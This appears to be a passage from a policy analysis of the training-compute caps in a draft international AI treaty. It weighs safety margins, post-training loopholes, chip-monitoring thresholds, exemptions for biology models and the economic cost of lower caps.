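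The margin also depends on which danger the treaty is meant to prevent. MIRI mainly wants to stop superintelligence, and in late 2025 it believed that frontier models were not dangerous in that sense. If so, the margin between the cap and superintelligence was probably more than 500-fold. But if the drafters also want to keep novices from getting help with biological weapons, the largest models of 2025 may already have been at or beyond the danger point, in which case the margin was at most 500-fold. MIRI considered the stricter aim of setting the limits so low that nobody would ever train a model better than existing ones. It recommends staying below the frontier for now, but only as a precaution, since it hopes that the unacceptable level is higher.

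### Models that already exceed the cap

The cap applies only to new training. People could keep using older models of any size, and could train them further within a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues include this limit because 50 to 100 existing models already exceed the cap. Governments cannot stop people from using the open-weight ones, but they can stop large modifications, which need many chips.

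Scher and colleagues cite arms control as a precedent for a cap below the largest existing models. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each. The comparison supports a limit below the current maximum, but it fails on the point that matters most for a margin, because nobody can scrap a file that thousands of people have already copied, whereas a navy can scrap a ship in front of foreign inspectors.

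If the danger point is 10^26 FLOP, gpt-oss-120B alone limits the margin to a factor of 20, even if the drafters forbid all new training, because the model already exists.

It can still stop the margin from shrinking further. A new model trained at 10^24 FLOP is initially weaker than gpt-oss-120B, but later models benefit from better pretraining methods, while the old model's pretraining is fixed. With threefold annual progress, new models at the cap catch up after about 1.5 years and are the better starting point from then on. A cap of 10^23 FLOP would delay this to about 3.6 years. If the research ban worked perfectly, new models would never catch up, and the old ones would determine the margin for as long as the treaty lasted.

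Since Scher and colleagues made their count in mid-2025, developers have released the open-weight models Kimi K2.5, Inkling and Muse Spark Open, and Moonshot planned to publish the parameters of Kimi K3. A treaty that took effect now would therefore start with a smaller margin than Scher and colleagues had in mind, whatever cap it set.

The separate limit on post-training matters most for these older models. The figures from earlier examples indicate what it would and would not stop:

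| Further training | Compute (FLOP) | Under the draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching Toolformer to use its tools | 9 × 10^18 | Allowed without a report |
| Imitating a million answers, for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 | 1.1 × 10^21 | Allowed without a report |
| Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 1 to 2 × 10^23 | Banned, but only just |
| Cursor's training for Composer 2 | About 9 × 10^24 | Banned, at about 90 times the limit |

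So the limit would stop heavy reinforcement learning (RL), provided that the work were declared or detected, but not distillation.

An absolute limit is also much stricter for large models than for small ones. It allows further training equal to 3% of the original compute for DeepSeek-V3 and 2% for gpt-oss-120B, but only 0.02% for a model of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Giving the largest model the same share of RL as DeepSeek-R1-Zero would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 200 times the limit. This favours the absolute limit, since the largest models are presumably closest to the danger point. But fine-tuning can work with less than 0.02% of the original compute, so some improvement would remain legal.

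### Whether successive runs count together

The limits apply to each run separately. Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues bans any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP, and the draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. It does not specify when one run ends and the next begins, and no article requires successive runs to be added together. A developer could therefore train an old model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP, save the result and train that again with the same amount. After ten rounds, the model would have received 9 × 10^23 FLOP of further training, nine times the limit, although no single run exceeded it.

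In practice, inspectors could prevent this, because they have to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP and can refuse a suspicious series.

Runs below 10^22 FLOP are harder to control, because developers can do them without reporting them or getting approval. Sixteen H100s can complete one in about a week, and could give a single model about 5 × 10^23 FLOP of further training in a year. A thousand chips in a declared data centre would need less than three hours for each run, and could reach a total of 10^24 FLOP after 100 runs, or 12 days. Inspectors would be monitoring these chips, but the text gives them no clear ground to object as long as each run stays below 10^22 FLOP.

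Scher and colleagues close the equivalent loophole for hardware by barring parties from splitting up a cluster to get below the size at which monitoring begins, or rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring. The draft also restricts research on training methods designed to evade the FLOP limits, but developers can split a run without such research. A similar clause for training could count all the compute that a model and its predecessors have received since the treaty began. The parties would then need to record each model's ancestry and decide how to count a model made by merging two others or by imitating another.

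In another respect, the text is stricter than its authors seem to intend. The commentary says the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training is meant for models that existed before the agreement, but the definition of post-training covers any training run after a model's pretraining, whenever the model was made. Read literally, the text forbids a developer from pretraining a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and then giving it 2 × 10^23 FLOP of RL, although the total is well below the cap. Negotiators would have to decide whether the limit should apply to new models. If it did, those models would receive less legal RL, and a hidden project might gain more by adding its own.

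California's existing law on frontier models, SB 53, includes fine-tuning and RL in the compute that it counts towards its threshold. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, the rule of thumb is that a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 11 times the limit in the draft treaty. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it is 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

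The European rule determines who must document and assess a modified model, but it doesn't forbid anything. It would be far too loose as a treaty limit. Composer 2 would easily exceed it, but it would allow nearly all the other post-training described so far, including the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining.

Pistillo and Villalobos address the same problem by lowering the threshold by up to about tenfold for models built on earlier ones. A tenfold reduction of a 10^24 FLOP cap gives 10^23, the same as the post-training limit in the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues give no derivation for that limit, so the match may be a coincidence. The tenfold figure is also an estimate of how much compute an ordinary developer saves by reusing a model, and a hidden project that tried harder might save more.

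### Objections to the limits

In the comments on MIRI's explanation, one reader observed that the cap of 10^24 FLOP is far below the thresholds in existing law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk from 10^25 FLOP, and SB 53 defines a frontier model from 10^26. Policymakers might therefore dismiss the cap as outside the range of serious policy. But the reader suspected that legislators had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility rather than safety. One of MIRI's authors agreed and said they had focused on the safety analysis and hoped it would also be useful to current regulators.

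The legal thresholds trigger duties, whereas the treaty cap is a ban, so they should be compared with care. The closest equivalent to the legal thresholds in the draft is the level at which monitoring begins, 10^22 FLOP, which is 1,000 times below the European threshold and 10,000 times below the Californian one. The laws are also meant for companies that develop models more or less openly, and a regulator can examine a model or change the rules later. A treaty has to allow for a state that improves a model in secret, so its limits should be lower even if everyone agrees on how capable a model must be to be dangerous. Legal thresholds can also be revoked. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as the first working example of a compute threshold, and President Trump revoked that order.

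Another objection concerns the rule on unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues would require every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility within 120 days of the agreement's start. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. Two standard servers with eight H100s each can go unmonitored, but a third in the same building puts all three under monitoring.

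One critic considered a limit of 16 chips too strict. At half of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 chips would take about 1,980 years to perform the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of the largest training runs, and those runs had not caused a catastrophe. If the goal is for a violator to take 50 years to reach the frontier, and algorithms become ten times more efficient in that time, the limit could be about 64 chips.

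In reply, one of the drafters attributed most of the disagreement to the choice of target. The draft aims to keep violators below 10^24 FLOP, not 5 × 10^26, and 16 chips can reach 10^24 in two years if they use the faster 8-bit format. Using the same format, 64 chips would reach 10^24 in six months and the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 18 days. The critic's allowance for better algorithms is also much too small for a period of 50 years, because algorithms that improve threefold a year improve tenfold in about two years.

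Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because very few individuals own that many and because smaller clusters are increasingly hard to find. They expect the technical body might later have to lower the limit, perhaps to 8. But MIRI admits that even clusters of 16 probably cannot be monitored reliably. If so, the rule does little to reduce G for very small projects, though they could not do much RL on a large model anyway.

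A more fundamental objection is that dangerous AI might require very little compute. Another reader of MIRI's explanation thought somebody might be able to build a superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, which is about 27 hours of work for one H100. The reader argued that nobody could enforce a limit that low, so a plan should not depend on enforcing it. When MIRI chose its thresholds, it considered that inspectors would notice 100,000 chips and a run of 10^26 FLOP much more easily than 1,000 chips and a run of 10^24 FLOP. This is a reason for a higher cap, but MIRI decided not to give it much weight.

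Scher and colleagues accept part of the premise, noting that current models need far more data than people do, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms exist. They respond with the ban on research and argue that governments should act soon, while dangerous training still takes large numbers of chips.

Training a model with 10^20 FLOP was not close to dangerous with 2025 methods. Models trained with 100 times as much compute had appeared harmless, according to Scher and colleagues. For 10^20 FLOP to achieve what 10^24 did then, training would have to become 10,000 times more efficient. That would take about eight years if efficiency tripled each year, or four years if it increased tenfold each year, though a single discovery could make it happen sooner. The objection is therefore a reason not to rely on any cap for very long, and lowering the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 would not resolve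 it.

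## What a margin costs in useful models

A lower cap forbids more models that would have been useful and harmless. MIRI, which proposes the lowest published cap, accepts that too low a cap would "leave a huge amount of value on the table". The size of that loss depends on which models the cap forbids and how much worse the permitted ones are.

### How many models a cap rules out

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that might have exceeded that threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models exceed 10^24 FLOP. At least 324 exceed 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

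Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how these numbers will grow. They assumed that total AI compute grows about fourfold a year and that developers spend 30 to 40% of it on training models for release. They divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The ranges below are their 90% intervals.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Models by mid-2025 | Forecast for end of 2026 | Forecast for end of 2028 |
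|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23 | At least 324 | None made | None made |
| Above 10^24 | 50 to 100 | None made | None made |
| Above 10^25 | 33 | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| Above 10^26 | 2 | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Above 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0 to 5) | 27 (9 to 56) |

Epoch AI similarly forecast about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with scenarios from about 60 to 500. The two forecasts are not independent, since both extrapolate from the same database of notable models. The database also misses many smaller models, since only 156 of the 324 above 10^23 FLOP were notable enough to be included. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, which fits the forecasts.

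Both forecasts assume that no treaty exists. Under a cap, most developers would train a smaller model rather than none, so the loss would mainly be in quality. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would cut training compute by a factor of 3 for a company that wanted to use 3 × 10^24, and by a factor of 100 for one that wanted 10^26. Better algorithms would gradually make up the difference. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, making the cap ten times lower delays models of a given quality by about two years. If it improves tenfold a year, the delay is one year. The delay becomes permanent if the treaty stops algorithmic progress or lowers the cap to offset it.

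### Biology models and exemptions

Some of the models just above 10^24 FLOP are scientific tools. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute built with Nvidia, learned from the DNA of more than 100,000 species, and Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* calls it the largest AI model for biology to date. The Decoder reports that it nearly matched the best existing models at spotting disease-causing changes in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Its larger version has 40 billion parameters and processed about 9.3 trillion tokens, each of them one letter of DNA. The rule of thumb for training compute gives

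6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* says that Evo 2 took about twice the compute of ESM3, a protein model, so ESM3 took roughly 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A cap of 10^25 would have allowed both models. A cap of 10^24 would have forbidden both, though ESM3 would have exceeded it only slightly. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 took at most 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP and would have been legal with the inspectors' approval.

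Even a cap of 10^25 FLOP may soon limit protein and DNA language models. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of the largest ones has been growing 3.7-fold a year. Starting from Evo 2's level in early 2025, that trend reaches 10^25 FLOP in about 14 months.

Scher and colleagues try to limit this loss with exemptions. Under Article IV of their draft, the treaty's technical body may exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else that its Director-General considers safe. An exempt project could train above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or could count on approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Either the United States or China could veto an exemption. A closely related treaty text is stricter and requires the Executive Council to approve exemptions in advance by a two-thirds vote.

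An exemption for self-driving cars seems fairly safe, because a model trained only on driving footage is a poor starting point for designing a pathogen, however much compute it took. Medicine is harder, because knowledge of how to treat a disease overlaps with knowledge of how to cause one. American policy has treated biology models as a special risk. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that the 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained mainly on biological sequences once training compute passed 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the order's general threshold. Villalobos and Atanasov surveyed more than 360 biology models and found that fewer than 3% had any safeguards against misuse, although the most capable ones tended to have more.

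Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the treaty body exempts a medical model trained with 10^25 FLOP. If a hidden project obtains the model and can adapt it for weapons work, the margin against biological danger shrinks tenfold, even though the cap is unchanged. The problem is worse if the "medical" model is a general language model with extra medical training, since a hidden project could adapt it for almost any purpose.

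Developers would also have a reason to describe general models as narrow ones. Under European law, models trained only for tasks such as chess or transcription already fall outside the rules for general-purpose AI, even above 10^24 FLOP, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel expects litigation over what counts as general. A treaty body could reduce this risk by judging an exempt model by its training data instead of its stated purpose, securing its parameters, and testing how capable experts can make it before anyone else gets access.

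Exemptions for biology models would not preserve all of AI's value to biologists. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a large language model, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Some of that use is presumably help with writing, which existing models do well.

### What tenfold more compute is worth at work

Very few experiments have measured how training compute affects anything an employer would pay for. The economist Ali Merali has run two. In the first, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 language models or with no AI. A tenfold increase in training compute made the translators 12.3% faster, raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations and increased their earnings per minute by 16.1%. The gains were four times as large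 for less skilled translators.

For the second experiment, described in another paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks, such as revising a financial report or evaluating contracts, took 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly assigned each participant either no AI or one of 13 models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if expert graders gave it at least 5 out of 7.

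Access to any of the models raised base earnings per minute by 81%. The difference between models was much smaller. Tenfold more compute cut the time per task by about 6%, or a minute and a half on a 25-minute task. This estimate is uncertain, since its p-value of about 0.31 corresponds to a 95% interval from roughly a 16% reduction in time to a 6% increase. The larger models also tended to be newer, so some of the effect may come from better algorithms.

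Merali also had graders score the quality of answers that models produced alone, on tasks that needed no outside tools. The models' scores rose by 0.51 points out of 7 for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6, compared with 3.5 for people without AI. But people working with a model scored about 4.3 whichever model they used. They improved the weaker models' drafts and made the stronger models' drafts worse. A lower cap would therefore reduce quality only a little where people rewrite the model's answers, and considerably more where they use the answers directly.

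Companies increasingly use models as agents, which the experiment could not test properly. In a summary of the work, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, Merali notes that participants had only a text chat, and the model could not run code or use tools. The tasks were also short, and the estimates leave out the effect of using more compute when the model runs. Each of these limits probably makes a better model look less valuable than it is.

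### Models never built and models still in use

A cap on new training takes no existing model away, and Merali's figures allow a rough estimate of how much value would remain. Merali calculates the effect of AI on American productivity over ten years as

share of tasks exposed to AI × average gain on those tasks × labour's share of costs.

With models improving at the recent rate, this is 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, or about 20%. If models stopped improving altogether, the gain on each task would stay at 81%, and the total would be about 9%. If training compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving, the total would be about 13%. So nearly half of the projected benefit comes from models that already exist, and probably more, because the 81% average includes some old, weak models.

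If a single tenfold cut makes every exposed task take 6% longer, the same formula implies that the ten-year gain falls by 1 to 2 percentage points. One percent of American output is about $300 billion a year.

These numbers could be far too high or far too low. Merali assumes that AI will be profitable to use on every exposed task. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who developed the framework Merali uses, estimated a total gain of only about 0.5%. But the formula ignores AI's effect on scientific research. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says that even if AI stayed at its present level, it would change the world about as much as the internet did, over some 20 years. In the *AI 2040* scenario, which allows much more capable systems before a pause, the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2033. If that is realistic, stopping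 early would cost far more than Merali's experiments could detect.

For some years, the choice between a cap of 10^25 FLOP and one of 10^24 might make little difference to people who can use the largest existing models. The biggest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold a year, new models would take 3.6 years to match the models from those runs under a 10^25 cap, and 5.7 years under a 10^24 cap. For the first 3.6 years, then, the existing models would be the better choice under either cap for work that requires the most capable model.

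Developers could update models as they go out of date. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows up to 10^23 FLOP of further training per run. That is enough to train DeepSeek-V3 on about 450 billion more tokens, or Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which needs much more compute per token, on about 41 billion. Either amount should cover several years of important news and research.

The loss would be greater for small models that are cheap to run. Developers often train these on far more data than their size seems to justify. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which a cap of 10^24 allows. Under a cap of 10^23, developers could train the same model on only about 2 trillion tokens. Hospitals or schools that want to run a model on their own computers would notice this more than customers of the largest AI companies would.

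### How far computation at the time of use can help

Under a cap on training compute, developers can still use more compute for each answer. In Ruiloba Portilla's study, models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score, but a smaller model uses less compute per token. If developers split a tenfold cut in training compute evenly between parameters and data, the model has about 3.2 times fewer parameters, so the compute per answer rises by a factor of 14 / 3.2, or roughly fourfold. If the price of AI keeps falling at recent rates, the decline would offset that increase for users within a couple of years.

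However, scores eventually level off, and the method works best where a program can recognise a good answer. For example, The Decoder reports that researchers had Evo 2 generate many DNA sequences and kept those that an evaluation function rated highly, which let them precisely control how tightly the DNA would be packed. There is no such function for a business strategy or a diagnosis.

Spare chips can also be used to run more copies of a model. Epoch AI points out that twice as many copies can do twice as much work, but it expects larger models to produce more output with the same amount of compute used to run them. Extra chips can therefore replace the quantity of a forbidden model's work more easily than the quality.

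Whatever helps lawful users can help a hidden project too. If using more compute per answer fully made up for a tenfold lower cap, the lower cap would provide no protection. Lawful users have nearly all the chips, which gives them an advantage in work that consists of billions of small tasks. But a project that wants one weapon design needs only one good answer, and might have enough compute for thousands of attempts.

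### What each tenfold cut buys

The earlier illustration gave the highest safe cap a central estimate of 10^26 FLOP and a spread of 1.12 on the logarithmic scale. The chance that a given cap is too high is then the share of a bell curve that lies below

(log10(cap) − 26) / 1.12.

For a cap of 10^25 this is −0.89, which corresponds to a chance of about 19%. The chance is about 4% at 10^24 and about 0.4% at 10^23.

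To compare these reductions with the cost, suppose that each tenfold cut costs 1% of economic output a year for ten years, or a tenth of one year's output in total. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that some state carries out the worst-case project. A cut is then worth making if the harm from a dangerous model, in years of output, is greater than

0.1 / (0.1 × reduction in the chance of danger).

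| Cut in the cap (FLOP) | Chance that the cap is too high | Existing models in the newly forbidden range, mid-2025 | Harm at which the cut breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 to 10^25 | 50% to 19% | 31 | 3 years of output |
| 10^25 to 10^24 | 19% to 4% | 17 to 67 | 7 years |
| 10^24 to 10^23 | 4% to 0.4% | At least 224 | 30 years |
| 10^23 to 10^22 | 0.4% to 0.02% | Unknown | 290 years |

Each cut to the cap adds less safety than the one before. Whether another cut is worth making depends mostly on which danger the treaty is meant to prevent. A very destructive cyberattack would probably cost less than seven years of output, whereas human extinction would cost more than any figure in the table. Two governments worried about different dangers could therefore agree on every probability here and still want caps that differ by a factor of 100.

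The assumption that every cut loses the same value is convenient but questionable. If value is measured by the number of models, each cut seems to lose more than the one before, judging by the third column. The first cut below the frontier loses the most, and later ones lose little, if value is instead measured by what developers spend. Kumar and Manning estimate that in 2023, models within a factor of 10 of the largest one used 90% of all training compute, and those in the next factor of 10 down used 8.6%. But once a treaty had forbidden the largest models, developers would move their money to the next size down, so the next cut would lose more than its past share of spending implies.

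The bell curve may also understate the value of very low caps. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the drafters' whole picture is wrong, and that the highest safe cap could then equally well be anywhere between 10^20 and 10^26 FLOP. Lowering the cap from 10^23 to 10^22 FLOP would then reduce the chance of danger by 1.2 percentage points instead of 0.35, and would break even at 86 years of output instead of 290.

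Existing models limit how much a lower cap can reduce the risk. If a hidden project can start from gpt-oss-120B, which was trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the chance of danger is at least 12% under any cap. In that case, lowering the cap from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP reduces the risk from 19% to 12%, and lowering it further has no benefit until better algorithms make new models a more useful starting point than existing ones.

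### The case for a wide margin

A cap that is too low is easier to correct than one that is too high. Governments can raise a low cap, though the world will have lost some years of benefit. By the time they find that a cap is too high, somebody may already have trained a dangerous model and copied its parameters. Scher and colleagues add that governments would then have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be much more intrusive. Because nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous, it makes sense to start with a low cap and raise it as evidence comes in.

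Raising the cap may be harder than this suggests, however. Under the draft, either the United States or China can block a change, and a government that thinks the cap holds its rival back more than itself has a reason to do so. The loss from delayed benefits can also be irreversible, since a patient who dies because a treatment arrived five years late gains nothing when the cap rises. Exemptions help only if the useful model is narrow enough to qualify.

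These replies weaken the argument but don't remove the asymmetry. A veto can keep a low cap in place too long, but a later agreement can still raise it. The replies are better reasons for the treaty to include a procedure for raising the cap than for it to start with a high one.

### The case for a narrow margin

Supporters of a higher cap can point to the possible loss of growth and medical research. Scher and colleagues concede this, and that their agreement forgoes beneficial capabilities and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. If advanced AI could double the economy every year, as *AI 2040* supposes, even a short unnecessary delay would be extremely expensive.

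But the draft treaty is meant to hold back the same systems that would produce such growth. *AI 2040* proposes pausing only when AI outperforms top human experts, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the plan goes ahead. The plan's supporters and MIRI thus disagree mainly about when AI becomes too dangerous and how much risk is acceptable. A somewhat smaller allowance for hidden post-training would not make those systems legal under MIRI's draft.

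A low cap could also reduce support for the treaty among governments. Only three of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from developers outside the United States and China, two from France's Mistral and one from Saudi Aramco. American and Chinese companies could keep using their large models, while other countries could never build their own. Scher and colleagues suggest offering such countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. This would give them the benefits of AI, but not the independence some of them want.

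Lowering the cap to widen the margin may make cheating more attractive. A thousand hidden chips can perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. That is 3 times a per-model cap of 10^25 FLOP and 30 times a cap of 10^24. In Gan's example, inspectors deter cheating if they catch at least 32% of attempts. If a wider margin reduced the value of restraint from 2.5 to 2.3 and raised the value of cheating from 3.2 to 3.4, they would have to catch at least 46%.

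The models already in use offset some of this temptation. A model secretly trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be weaker than the largest models from 2025, which both countries could still run legally, so at first a country would gain little general ability by cheating. The incentive would grow as better algorithms let new models outperform the 2025 models, and it would be strongest for a state without access to them.
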